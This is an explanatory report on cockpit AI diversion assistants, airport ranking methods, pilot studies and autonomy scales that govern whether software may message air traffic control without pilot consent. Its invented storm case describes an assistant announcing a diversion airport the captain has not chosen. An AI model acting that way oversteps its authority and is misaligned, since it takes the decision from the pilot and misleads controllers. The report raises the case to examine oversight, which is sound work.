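# Pilot awareness and consent when cockpit AI contacts air traffic control, airports or airlines

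## What a diversion is and who has to be told

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. Crews divert when a storm closes the destination, a passenger needs a hospital, something on the aircraft fails, or delays have used too much fuel. The decision belongs to the pilot in command, who on an airliner is the captain and is legally responsible for the flight. Somebody then has to tell air traffic controllers, who must move other aircraft out of the way; the new airport, which was not expecting the flight; and the airline, which will have an aeroplane and its passengers in the wrong city.

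Researchers and manufacturers have built cockpit assistants, software that gathers information, makes recommendations or acts for the crew during flight. Some of these assistants can recommend an airport. Some aircraft systems can also send outgoing messages (any voice, data or transponder signal to someone outside the aircraft) without a pilot's approval. How much the pilots should know about such a message before it is sent, and whether one of them should have to approve it, depends a good deal on how diversions work when people handle them without software.

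Nobody publishes an official count of diversions. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), cites estimates that 0.2 to 0.3 percent of flights in American and European airspace divert, and remarks that individual pilots rarely face the problem. At that rate, a short-haul pilot flying 400 legs a year would divert about once a year, so the remark probably fits long-haul crews, or unforeseen diversions, better than it fits pilots in general.

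Weather and fuel diversions are better prepared than others because flight planners pick two alternate airports before departure. *Annex 2* (2024), the rules of the air from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), defines an alternate as an aerodrome that has the necessary services, suits the aircraft's performance and is open at the expected time of use. After a heart attack or a hydraulic leak, both airports may be too far away or unsuitable, and the two pilots then have to find another in flight.

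### How a crew decides

One pilot flies while the other works the radio, runs the checklists and looks things up. Once the aircraft is under control, many crews use a structured method to avoid settling on the first airport that comes to mind. A common one is FOR-DEC, which Lufthansa and the German Aerospace Center developed in the 1990s. The six phases below follow *FOR-DEC* (2022), an entry on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, and are applied here to an engine failure in cruise.

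- Facts: what is going on? One engine has stopped, and the pilots establish their position, fuel and remaining systems.
- Options: which airports can the aircraft reach?
- Risks and benefits: what speaks for and against each? An aircraft with a failed engine can land in less crosswind than usual, so the nearest runway may drop out.
- Decision: which airport?
- Execution: who does what, when and how? One pilot sets up the new route. The other tells the controller, the cabin crew and the airline.
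- Check: is everything still all right? If the wind shifts or the runway closes, the pilots go round again.

Crews announce a diversion in the execution phase, after they have decided to divert. They may also talk to people on the ground earlier, to get weather or ask the airline about passenger handling, but these questions don't commit anyone to a diversion.

Collecting the facts takes time because they come from different sources. Weather information comes from controllers, the pre-flight briefing or the aircraft's radar. Pilots check the state of the aircraft on a cockpit display and get passenger arrangements from the airline by satellite phone. Niermann and colleagues report that the whole process can take up to 20 minutes. In their simulator study, the two pilots sat apart and faced a deliberately complex scenario, so 20 minutes is better read as an upper limit than as a typical time.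 Even in ten minutes, an airliner at 450 knots covers 75 nautical miles. By then, an airport that was within reach at the start may no longer be, and a better one may have come within reach without either pilot considering it.

According to SKYbrary's *Decision-Making Training (OGHFA BN)*, success under time pressure often means making a choice that is good enough to keep the flight safe, even if it isn't the best possible one. Every diversion costs money and annoys passengers, but failing to divert can be catastrophic.

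### Who hears about it, and what they do

The controller is usually the first to be told of a diversion. If there is no emergency, the controller treats it as a change of destination that needs a new clearance. An emergency is either distress, which a pilot announces with the word "Mayday", or urgency, announced with "Pan-Pan". In the US, *Chapter 10. Emergencies* of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controllers' handbook requires controllers to treat a flight as an emergency if they believe it is one, even when the pilot has used neither word. They offer what help they can, pass detailed information on an aircraft in distress to the control centre for that area, and coordinate the other facilities that assist. The UK military's *Regulatory Article 3311* has controllers warn other aircraft and, where possible, keep them off the frequency. Controllers there also inform the Distress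 and Diversion cell, a Royal Air Force unit at Swanwick. The cell also serves civil aircraft that have declared an emergency on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency, according to the *CAP 493 Supplementary Instruction* from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's civil regulator.

The airport usually hears about a diversion from controllers, since the pilots are busy. According to the same military article, the controllers handling the arrival alert the airport's emergency services so that fire crews are ready before the aircraft arrives. The tower needs a free runway, and FAA controllers must also keep aircraft and vehicles off the routes that emergency vehicles need across the airfield.

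The airline has more to arrange: fuel for the onward flight, a gate, ground staff, perhaps a fresh crew, and a way to get people home. When a Ryanair flight from Pisa to Prestwick in Scotland diverted to Manchester in October 2025, the passengers faced about five hours by road, according to AvGeekery, an aviation news site. The airline is also the only recipient with a commercial stake in the decision. US accident investigators recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule, according to an FAA circular on airline operational control.

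### Voice, datalink and transponder

Crews near land mostly use voice over VHF radio. The FAA's manual for pilots, the *AIM* (2023), gives a preferred order for emergency calls, which begins with "Mayday" or "Pan-Pan" spoken three times, followed by the name of the station addressed and the aircraft's identification. The advantages of voice are that a reply comes within seconds and other pilots on the frequency hear the exchange.

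Datalink carries text between aircraft and ground. The controller-pilot service, CPDLC, mainly uses a fixed list of messages. It is the primary channel for connected aircraft beyond VHF range over the oceans, with voice as a backup. Five messages from the list in the FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* matter most in a diversion.

| Message from the aircraft | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DIVERTING TO (position) VIA (route) | The aircraft is diverting; the crew may send this without coordinating with the controller first |
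| PAN PAN PAN | Urgent situation |
| MAYDAY MAYDAY MAYDAY | Emergency |
| (time) OF FUEL REMAINING AND (number) SOULS ON BOARD | Fuel left, in time, and people on board |
| CANCEL EMERGENCY | The emergency is over |

All five messages are reports, and none calls for a datalink reply on aircraft with FANS 1/A, a datalink standard for oceanic flying. With a message such as REQUEST DIRECT TO, the crew needs an answer before it can act. So the list already separates requests, which the controller decides on, from reports, which inform the controller of a fact.

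The emergency messages get no datalink reply, so the controller has to confirm receipt some other way. Honeywell (2021), which makes the cockpit equipment, explains that when a crew sends a Mayday or Pan by CPDLC, the aircraft automatically starts sending position reports marked "emergency" through ADS-C, a separate reporting service. These continue until the crew switches the mode off or sends CANCEL EMERGENCY, so one selection by a pilot sets off a stream of messages that no pilot approves individually. Honeywell also says that US en-route controllers can read an emergency message but cannot acknowledge it by CPDLC, so crews should expect a voice call, and that the ATN B1 datalink in European airspace does not carry emergency messages.

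The transponder conveys the least information of these channels. It answers ground radar with a four-digit code, and 7700 means emergency. According to the FAA's *Emergency Services Available to Pilots*, that code normally triggers an alarm or special indicator at all control positions of a radar facility. It does not convey the reason for the emergency or the aircraft's destination, and it does not reach controllers if the aircraft is outside radar coverage. Under the 2023 manual, pilots therefore keep their assigned code while they are in radio contact and use 7700 when they cannot make contact immediately.

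### The pilot in command's authority

The US rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3, eCFR) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. ICAO's international rule gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" and makes that pilot responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". The drafters presumably had a copilot in mind, but on a plain reading the captain is also responsible while the autopilot is flying.

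This authority comes with a duty to tell people. Under 14 CFR 91.123, in the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot who deviates from a clearance in an emergency must notify air traffic control as soon as possible. The FAA's *Chapter 6. Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that the pilot must then obtain an amended clearance. So a captain may turn first and report afterwards. A busy crew puts off the report, which is the best reason to have software help with it.

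On scheduled US airline flights, the captain shares responsibility with an aircraft dispatcher, who follows the flight from the ground. Under 14 CFR 121.533, both are responsible for planning the flight, delaying it and releasing it. The dispatcher then monitors its progress, passes on safety information, and can cancel or re-plan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as released. During flight time, however, the captain commands the aircraft and crew and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

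FAA (2010) lawyers explained in a letter what happens when the captain and dispatcher disagree about whether there is an emergency. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must notify the captain, find out what the captain has decided, and document it. The dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's determination, and may declare one and act alone only when communication with the captain is impossible. Under section 121.557 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, whichever of them uses emergency authority must keep air traffic control and the dispatch centres fully informed. These rules are for people, and regulators are writing others for AI, but the problem is closely related. Even a dispatcher with good information and shared legal responsibility must ask the captain before acting if the captain can be reached.

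### Why a message is an action

An outgoing message can be as serious as a turn or a descent, as an incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport showed in November 2019. A pilot of the Spanish airline Air Europa was instructing a trainee while passengers boarded for Madrid, and accidentally activated the hijacking alert code, according to DutchNews.nl's *Pilot in Schiphol security scare was instructing a trainee at the time* (2019). The authorities locked down a pier. They also sent an arrest unit and two trauma helicopters, closed several gates and held landing aircraft at a remote position, according to Aviation24.be's *Suspicious situation on board Air Europa Airbus A330 at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport*. Dutch military police announced at about 19:30 that they were investigating, according to the BBC's *Schiphol airport*. The passengers and crew left the aircraft at around 20:40, and the airline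 issued a public correction about ten minutes later.

None of the people who responded had made a mistake. The signal they received is meant to make them act at once, without calling the cockpit to check that the pilot intended it. A later correction, such as a CANCEL EMERGENCY message on datalink, can end the response but cannot undo it. Frequent false alarms can also make recipients complacent, as the FAA notes about accidental signals from crash locator beacons, which look exactly like real ones and lead to expensive searches.

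A message can go out without the crew's awareness, without their consent, or without both. Awareness means that the crew knows what the system has done, is doing and will do next. Consent means that the system acts only after a pilot has approved that action. At Schiphol the crew lacked awareness. The pilot had activated the code by hand, so a rule requiring a pilot to press something before a message leaves would not have stopped it.

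A pilot can be fully aware of an action without having consented to it. Suppose a pilot mentions a rough-running engine and declines to declare an emergency, and the controller replies that fire crews will be standing by anyway. This is lawful in the United States. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, explains that controllers can declare an emergency for an aircraft in distress to get help moving. An older FAA order, *Chapter 5. Emergency Services*, lists three parties who may declare one: the pilot, staff of the control facility, and officials responsible for the aircraft's operation. For airline dispatchers, the 2010 letter is narrower than that last entry suggests. The controller's declaration does little to limit the captain's authority, since it summons help and leaves the choice of airport with the captain. A message that names an airport the captain has not chosen would interfere more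 with that authority.

### A storm case

In an invented example, a storm closes the destination while an aircraft is circling nearby with 70 minutes of fuel. It must land with 30 minutes' worth remaining, the reserve that AvGeekery gives for commercial aircraft under EU rules, so it can fly for 40 more minutes before landing. Airport A is 20 minutes away, B is 30 and C is 40. If those flight times stay fixed while the crew decides, the time available to consider each airport is 40 minutes less the flight time to it.

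| Airport | Flight time | Longest the crew can deliberate | Fuel at landing if it leaves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 min | 70 − 30 − 20 = 20 min | 50 min |
| B | 30 min | 70 − 30 − 30 = 10 min | 40 min |
| C | 40 min | 70 − 30 − 40 = 0 min | 30 min |

The crew can keep A open for 20 minutes and B for 10, but must choose C immediately or lose it. This assumes fixed distances, which suits a holding pattern; an aircraft in cruise would be moving towards some airports and away from others. A crew that took the full 20 minutes from the simulator study would have only A left and would arrive there with exactly the reserve fuel.

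Diverting can leave a crew in a difficult position, because the storm may reach the alternate airport too. A Prestwick-bound Ryanair crew made three failed landing attempts in Storm Amy, at Prestwick and then Edinburgh, before diverting to Manchester (AVweb, 2025). They landed with about 220 kilograms of fuel, enough for roughly six more minutes of flight according to AvGeekery. UK accident investigators opened an inquiry into what they called a serious incident.

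Suppose the invented flight has a cockpit assistant, and in the sixth minute it tells the controller that the aircraft is diverting to A, while the captain is leaning towards B. The controller begins clearing a path to A, and A calls out its fire crews. B drops out of reach at minute ten, so the pilots have four minutes to notice the message, call the controller and correct it, and they wanted those same minutes to decide where to land. If neither pilot notices, they may first learn of the message when the controller clears them to A, which neither of them has chosen.

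## How a diversion assistant chooses airports

The invented assistant in the storm case had to put airport A at the top of a list before it could tell the controller about it. Researchers have built several prototypes that produce such a list. NASA has the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), and the German Aerospace Center has the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) and the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA). A Spanish, Italian and French team made HARVIS for airliners flown by one pilot. COMBI, from the French company Thales, is the rerouting assistant in HAIKU, an EU-funded research project. All five follow roughly the same steps. Something triggers a search, then the software collects data, drops unsafe airports, ranks the rest and shows the crew its reasons.

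### From trigger to shortlist

Either the aircraft or a pilot can start the search for a diversion airport. In the simulator trials described in *HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022), the software detected an engine failure by itself, but the pilot had to report a sick passenger. EIAAA runs throughout the flight and always lists three airports. When a problem occurs, the crew selects a medical, technical or "land ASAP" mode. Niermann and colleagues want the aircraft to be able to select the mode in future. This would save a step, but a faulty sensor could then change the list without any action by the crew.

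EIAAA then evaluates 16 categories of information, including runways, forecast weather, traffic and airline rules. Much of the work is combining them. For example, failed flaps or thrust reversers increase the landing distance, so a runway that was adequate before the fault may be too short. EIAAA cannot yet read faults directly from the aircraft.

Passenger needs can outweigh distance. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, gives an example in which NASA's planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver for a medical emergency. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport.

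For less urgent diversions, HARVIS uses one neural network to predict from weather reports which runway the airport will be using, and another to predict the flight path to it from records of earlier flights. In a severe emergency, it uses a geometric path search instead. Language models would be a riskier source for this information. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, tested cockpit interfaces on 23 pilots in simulated versions of fatal accidents. Sparing, well-timed alerts improved safety, but a naive design could cause more fatal accidents because the language model made things up.

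Next, EIAAA removes airports where the approach or landing would exceed limits set by the manufacturer, the regulator or the airline. If no airport qualifies, it lists those with the lowest risk, tells the crew that using them would exceed the limits, and leaves the crew to choose which limit to break. In the storm case, airport C qualifies only if the aircraft leaves at once.

A filter cannot remove an airport for a reason missing from its data. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, asked three pilots what they would do if the best-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone that the software had no information about. One answered that a system with so much influence on the decision would have to be reliable enough to recognise such things, a reasonable demand that no developer can fully meet.

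### Ranking airports A, B and C

The clearest description of a ranking method comes from Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, who built an assistant for an experiment. Each airport gets a subscore on each criterion, and its total is the weighted sum:

score(a) = w₁ × s₁(a) + w₂ × s₂(a) + … + wₙ × sₙ(a)

Here a is an airport, w is the weight of a criterion and s is the airport's subscore on it. Missing a target lowers the subscore more than beating it by the same amount raises it. For example, if m is the margin by which the airport beats the target, negative if it misses, s could be m when m is zero or more and 3m when m is negative. The factor of 3 is only an illustration.

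This example uses three targets for the storm case: at least 40 minutes of fuel at landing, at most 20 knots of crosswind, and at most a two-hour coach journey to the original destination. One unit of margin is 10 minutes of fuel, 10 knots of crosswind or one hour on the coach. The fuel figures come from the storm case, and the others are invented. Subscores are in brackets.

| Airport | Fuel at landing | Crosswind | Coach journey |
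|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 min (+1) | 20 kt (0) | 3 h (−3) |
| B | 40 min (0) | 15 kt (+0.5) | 1 h (+1) |
| C | 30 min (−3) | 10 kt (+1) | 30 min (+1.5) |

Fuel has a weight of 5 and crosswind a weight of 1. The coach journey has a weight of 1 in the first set of totals and 2 in the second.

| Airport | Total, journey weight 1 | Total, journey weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 0 − 3 = **2** | 5 + 0 − 6 = −1 |
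| B | 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0 + 0.5 + 2 = **2.5** |
| C | −15 + 1 + 1.5 = −12.5 | −15 + 1 + 3 = −11 |

The assistant recommends airport A with the lower journey weight and airport B with the higher one. The two airports tie at a weight of 1.125, so a small adjustment is enough to change the recommendation.

The order can also change when nobody changes a weight. If the journey weight stays at 2 and the aircraft circles for six minutes, the filter will have removed C by then. A would have 44 minutes of fuel at landing and scores 2 − 6 = −4. B would have 34 minutes, which is below target, and scores −9 + 0.5 + 2 = −6.5. B led at the start, but A moved ahead after three and a half minutes. A captain who read the list at the start could still favour B in the sixth minute, when the invented assistant told the controller about A.

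Developers choose the starting weights, and most of these prototypes let the crew change them. NASA's planner had preset weights for each of 13 situations, which users could change before running the search again. EIAAA changes its weights with the mode and also lets pilots reorder the priorities. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, some pilots edited the criteria until their favourite airport was recommended and took that as confirmation, but it was weak confirmation because they had supplied the answer themselves. One pilot could not get his airport to the top however he adjusted the criteria, so he reconsidered.

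The software then has to show why it ranked the airports as it did. EIAAA colours its top three airports and draws a ring around each that fills up as the rating improves, so a pilot can see whether the top airport is rated much higher than the next two. IPAS gives each airport an overall rating and six icons, for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. NASA's planner shows its weights and gives distances in nautical miles instead of points.

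In Zhang and colleagues' study, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the software's numbers included, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. This matters in the storm case, where C's fuel could appear as 30 minutes or as zero depending on whether the reserve is included.

### How the prototypes fared with pilots

| Prototype | Participants | Task | Comparison |
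|---|---|---|---|
| ACFP | 4 dispatchers, 2 pilots | Diverted flights from a simulated ground station | The same planner without visible weights or electronic checklists |
| HARVIS | 8 pilots | Two emergencies in an A320 simulator | None |
| IPAS, version for routine flight | 18 pilots | Two scenarios in an A320 simulator | More or less explanation |
| EIAAA | 18 airline pilots | Workshops on the interface | None |
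| COMBI | 6 pilots | Guided walk through a mock-up | Three versions of the assistant |

None of these studies included a comparison group of pilots diverting with today's tools, so they can't show how much an assistant improves the choice of airport.

In the NASA study, each participant followed up to 30 aircraft and made about six diversions in each of two 50-minute sessions. Participants were more confident that they had chosen appropriate airports when they could see the weights and checklists, rating this 7.8 out of 9, compared with 6.3 when they could not. These ratings don't show whether the airports were better. The participants neither agreed nor disagreed that they would rely on the recommendations without hesitation. When asked about a very hard task with little time, they agreed that they would, with averages of 8.0 and 7.3, although they would then have the least time to check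 the recommendations.

The eight HARVIS pilots took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport after the engine failure, and 3 minutes 37 seconds in the medical emergency. Bejarano and colleagues consider this quick compared with the traditional process, which they did not time. All eight pilots found the assistant useful, and seven would use it in operations. Their main complaint was that it displayed too much data. They also missed having a second pilot to discuss the choice with, because the assistant never challenged their reasons for preferring an airport.

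The pilots' choices are more informative than their ratings. Bejarano and colleagues describe six of the eight decisions after the engine failure. Only one pilot chose the top-ranked airport. Two chose the second and third options because the runways were longer, two flew further to familiar airports with maintenance hangars, and one preferred to continue to a big airport. In the medical emergency, four of the eight flew to a bigger airport further away, and another narrowed the list to three and said he would have to talk to the authorities and the airline before deciding.

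Evidence for the two German systems mostly concerns whether pilots like them. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, found that pilots were willing to use IPAS in routine flight and gave it about 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Additional explanation did not significantly change how trustworthy they found it, though in the second session the group given more detail felt better informed about how far to trust it. Djartov and Würfel (2025), in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, report that pilots also received the emergency version well. Niermann and colleagues write that EIAAA significantly reduces pilots' mental load, but they publish no workload measurements.

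EIAAA also favours airports ahead of the aircraft, because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decides. Niermann and colleagues found that crews more readily accept an airport ahead, especially within about 30 degrees of the current heading, and they compare this to passengers who overlook an emergency exit behind them. The more closely a ranking follows this preference, the less it will help crews notice airports behind them.

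*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that COMBI's calculation takes less than a minute for up to three airports, while a crew takes 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable one. The first figure covers only computing time, and the second covers a crew's whole search. The HARVIS pilots still needed about four minutes to choose from a ranked list.

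More evidence should come from the EU-funded JARVIS project, which tested a cockpit assistant called AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. DLR recorded where the pilots looked and what strategic decisions they made about the rest of the flight, and was still analysing the results in November (DLR, 2025).

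### Exchanging intentions

Thales developed COMBI for military crews who work with several intelligent systems at once, such as drones. It translates the operator's high-level goals, which Thales calls "intentions", for those systems and passes information back to the operator. The HAIKU team adapted the idea to airliners. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024) treat the pilot and the assistant as a single system to be designed as a whole. They hope that a shared vocabulary of intentions will help the pilot and assistant make faster, better decisions.

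Hentati, Letouze and colleagues describe a diversion assistant in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*. The pilot uses an on-screen triangle to rank three intentions: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", which roughly means keeping the pilot's mental load down. The assistant proposes routes and shows how much each route contributes to each intention. Safety is not negotiable, and the screen shows it as a grey bar fixed at 100 percent.

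An intention is in effect a set of weights expressed in words. In the storm case, putting passenger comfort first would work much like raising the weight of the coach journey, and could move B above A. A busy pilot can state a goal faster than they can adjust a dozen weights, but has to trust the developers' interpretation of the goal. The six pilots understood passenger comfort and profitability well but found cognitive comfort harder to assess. Hentati and colleagues concluded that crews would need training in the model behind each intention.

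The pilots tried three versions on a flight from Marseille to Munich in different weather. The decision-support version always offered three routes that served the first intention. The cooperative version offered only one route when the threat was minor. The collaborative version offered two routes. One spread the losses evenly over the other two intentions, and the second weighed those losses against the gain on the first intention. These versions correspond to different levels on the European regulator's scale for AI.

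Overall, the pilots preferred the version with three routes. They decided fastest with the cooperative version, which offered only one, and Hentati and colleagues suspect that they sometimes accepted that route even if it wasn't the best one for them. The study can't confirm this because it had only six pilots and used a mock-up, but pilots who see one acceptable route have little reason to look for another.

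COMBI's intentions describe what the pilot wants from a diversion but don't name an airport. The clearest sign that the pilot has chosen one comes later, when they ask to load a proposed route into the flight management system.

### Finished recommendations and continuous support

Pilots often start deciding where to divert before anything has gone wrong. One of the three pilots Storath and colleagues interviewed said he checked throughout a flight whether he could land at the surrounding airports, and some airlines require crews to have such a plan ready. Another had diverted four or five times in twelve years and doubted that pilots would accept a tool they used only for diversions. Storath and colleagues concluded that a diversion is more a process than a single choice, and that software may help most by keeping pilots informed throughout.

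Zhang and colleagues tested this idea against the more usual design, in which software hands over a finished recommendation. They recruited 32 professional pilots, all but two of them first officers. Each flew alone in an A320 simulator with a tablet alongside, and eight pilots used each of four versions of the assistant:

- Recommendations: once an emergency occurred, the tablet ranked the airports and marked up to three of them.
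- Continuous support: the tablet showed surrounding airports throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. It never recommended an airport.
- Combined: continuous support in normal flight, and recommendations in an emergency.
- Baseline: the same map and table of airport data, available only in an emergency and without any AI.

All 32 pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. When an engine failed during the climb on a flight from Geneva to London, 30 of them chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was also the assistant's first recommendation. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, all but one chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro, and the pilots without AI chose it almost as uniformly as the rest. A focus group of four other pilots had expected crews to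 prefer Faro or a return to Tenerife.

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternate. But it did not take into account the many other Hamburg-bound flights that would also be diverting there. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it.

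| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved over baseline, engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Pilots who received only recommendations were six times as likely to miss the problem as pilots with no AI. This is the best experimental evidence that a ranked list can narrow what pilots think about, but the groups were small. The increase was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.92 to 39. Pilots with continuous support or the combined version did not differ significantly from pilots with no AI, and the groups were too small to show that continuous support is safer than recommendations.

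The pilots' spoken reasoning helps explain the difference. Two pilots in the group with recommendations thought of the traffic, and both had set the list aside and worked out their own options. Continuous support also had a bias, because the tablet highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots considered the runways usable but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it was partly why he looked at Hanover.

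Recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support either. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference was only marginally significant. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check a suggestion they had not prepared for. Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on. The four groups took about equally long in the Hamburg case, which had no time pressure.

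Afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful thing about the system was having the information in one place. Several said the table was essentially what crews at some airlines fill in by hand for FOR-DEC. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot said a captain should not name a favourite airport first, because the first officer will tend to agree. Some suggested that the software should likewise show its recommendation only after the pilots have formed their own view.

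Zhang and colleagues tested pilots one at a time, so none had a colleague who could point out an overlooked factor such as traffic. A normal two-pilot crew might have caught more of these mistakes, or both pilots might have followed the same list.

### Why a ranking is not a decision

If HARVIS had told air traffic control about its top-ranked airport as soon as the engine failed, the message would have been wrong for at least five of the eight pilots. Each would have had to call the controller, with an engine out, to correct a diversion nobody had chosen. This could have happened even with the software working properly, because it ranks airports by how they score on the available data with the current weights. The pilots also considered other factors, such as their own familiarity with an airport, and one wanted to hear from the airline first.

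The Hamburg case shows why the order of calls matters. Some pilots said they would ask air traffic control how busy Hanover was, and the experimenters then told them it was running out of room. An assistant that announced a diversion to Hanover would reach the same controller but prompt them to start planning for an arrival.

DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes trials of an AI co-pilot in a small Pipistrel aircraft, during which pilots acted out a passenger's medical emergency. The system relieved the pilot of "tasks like suggesting a diversion or contacting air traffic control". The pilot can easily ignore a bad suggestion, but other people will start acting on a bad message.

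In the NASA ground-station study, the planner ranked the airports and a ground operator discussed them with the pilot. Once they agreed, the operator sent the new route to the cockpit by datalink, and the pilot asked air traffic control for approval.

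## Ways of dividing authority between pilot and system

In that NASA arrangement people sent every message. A designer who wants software to take over some of the talking has five basic options:

- Inform only: the software shows the crew what it has found, and a pilot contacts the ground.
- Act after consent: the software prepares a message and sends it once a pilot has approved it.
- Act unless vetoed: the software shows the message and opens a veto window, a stated time in which a pilot can stop it. If nobody does, the message goes.
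- Act and then report: the software sends the message and tells the crew afterwards.
- Act silently: the software sends the message, and the crew find out only if they look or if somebody outside mentions it.

Crews can also give standing permission, approving a defined action in advance under defined conditions. Before departure, they might agree that the assistant may tell the airline about a diversion as soon as the captain has chosen an airport. Although the pilots consented to this message, it may go out nine hours later, when it will feel to them like "act and then report" and they may have forgotten agreeing to it.

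### Sheridan's ten levels

MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked arrangements like these in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea equipment. The table paraphrases the version of their scale that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, and adds how an outgoing message would be handled at each level.

| Level | Division of work | Option for a message |
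|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | No assistant |
| 2 | The computer offers all the alternatives | Inform only |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | Inform only |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | Inform only |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Act after consent |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Act unless vetoed |
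| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person | Act and then report |
| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the person if asked | Act silently |
| 9 | The computer acts, and tells the person if it decides to | Act silently |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person | Act silently |

Level 5 is the highest level that requires the pilot's consent, and level 7 is the highest that guarantees the pilot will be told. Level 6 is a problem because the software treats silence as approval, so it cannot distinguish a pilot who agrees from one who is reading a checklist. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the EUROCONTROL paper that described COMBI, also covers a digital assistant for remote control towers that takes certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. While the assistant works, the controller's job is to watch for deviations, such as an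 aircraft that fails to leave the runway. A pilot dealing with a failed engine has less attention to spare, so a veto period that is long enough for a tower controller may be too short for the pilot.

Level 5 also has a weakness, because a pilot can approve an action without understanding everything the approval covers. A pilot who taps airport A on a tablet may want to see more about A or load the route there, but a designer could make the same tap also send the controller a message that the aircraft is diverting to A.

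### Four stages, four levels

The ten levels treat choosing and acting as one job. In the 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding between alternatives, and acting on the decision.

EIAAA, the German assistant that always lists three airports, is highly automated in the first two stages. It is at level 3 for deciding, because it narrows the options and leaves the choice to the crew, and at level 1 for acting, because a pilot makes the radio call. The invented assistant in the storm case could use the same data and produce the same ranking, so a crew comparing the two screens might see no difference until the controller called.

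The datalink Mayday described earlier divides authority in nearly the opposite way. A pilot notices the problem, judges it and decides what to do without help, and only the position reports that follow are automatic. These reports take little authority from the captain because they involve no choice.

If the software sends a message naming a diversion airport before the crew has picked one, it has chosen the airport as well as sent the message, even if the designer meant to automate only the radio call. So a developer can automate position reports without touching the captain's decision, but automating "diverting to A" takes over that decision unless the captain has already decided on A.

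### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its scale for AI on the same four stages. The HARVIS project had already adapted them by separating software that supports a person at some stage from software that performs the stage automatically. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, further divides the automatic functions by how much authority the person keeps. It defines authority as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member".

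| Level | EASA's name | What the system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the person choose | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts, while the person can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions fairly independently, while the person can intervene in every action | Partial |
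| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Operates under a person who can override selected decisions when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Operates with nobody able to override it | None |

Under EASA's rules, an applicant in doubt about a system's level should assume the higher one. A system that meets several levels takes the highest, considering its full capability, and that level stays fixed in operation. An assistant that only gives advice in cruise, but can decide on and send a Mayday if the pilot collapses, is therefore always classified at the level of its Mayday function.

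Issue 02 assigns levels only to systems that contain machine learning. The weighted sum that ranked airports A, B and C contains no machine learning, so an assistant built entirely on such formulas would have no level, no matter how many messages it sent.

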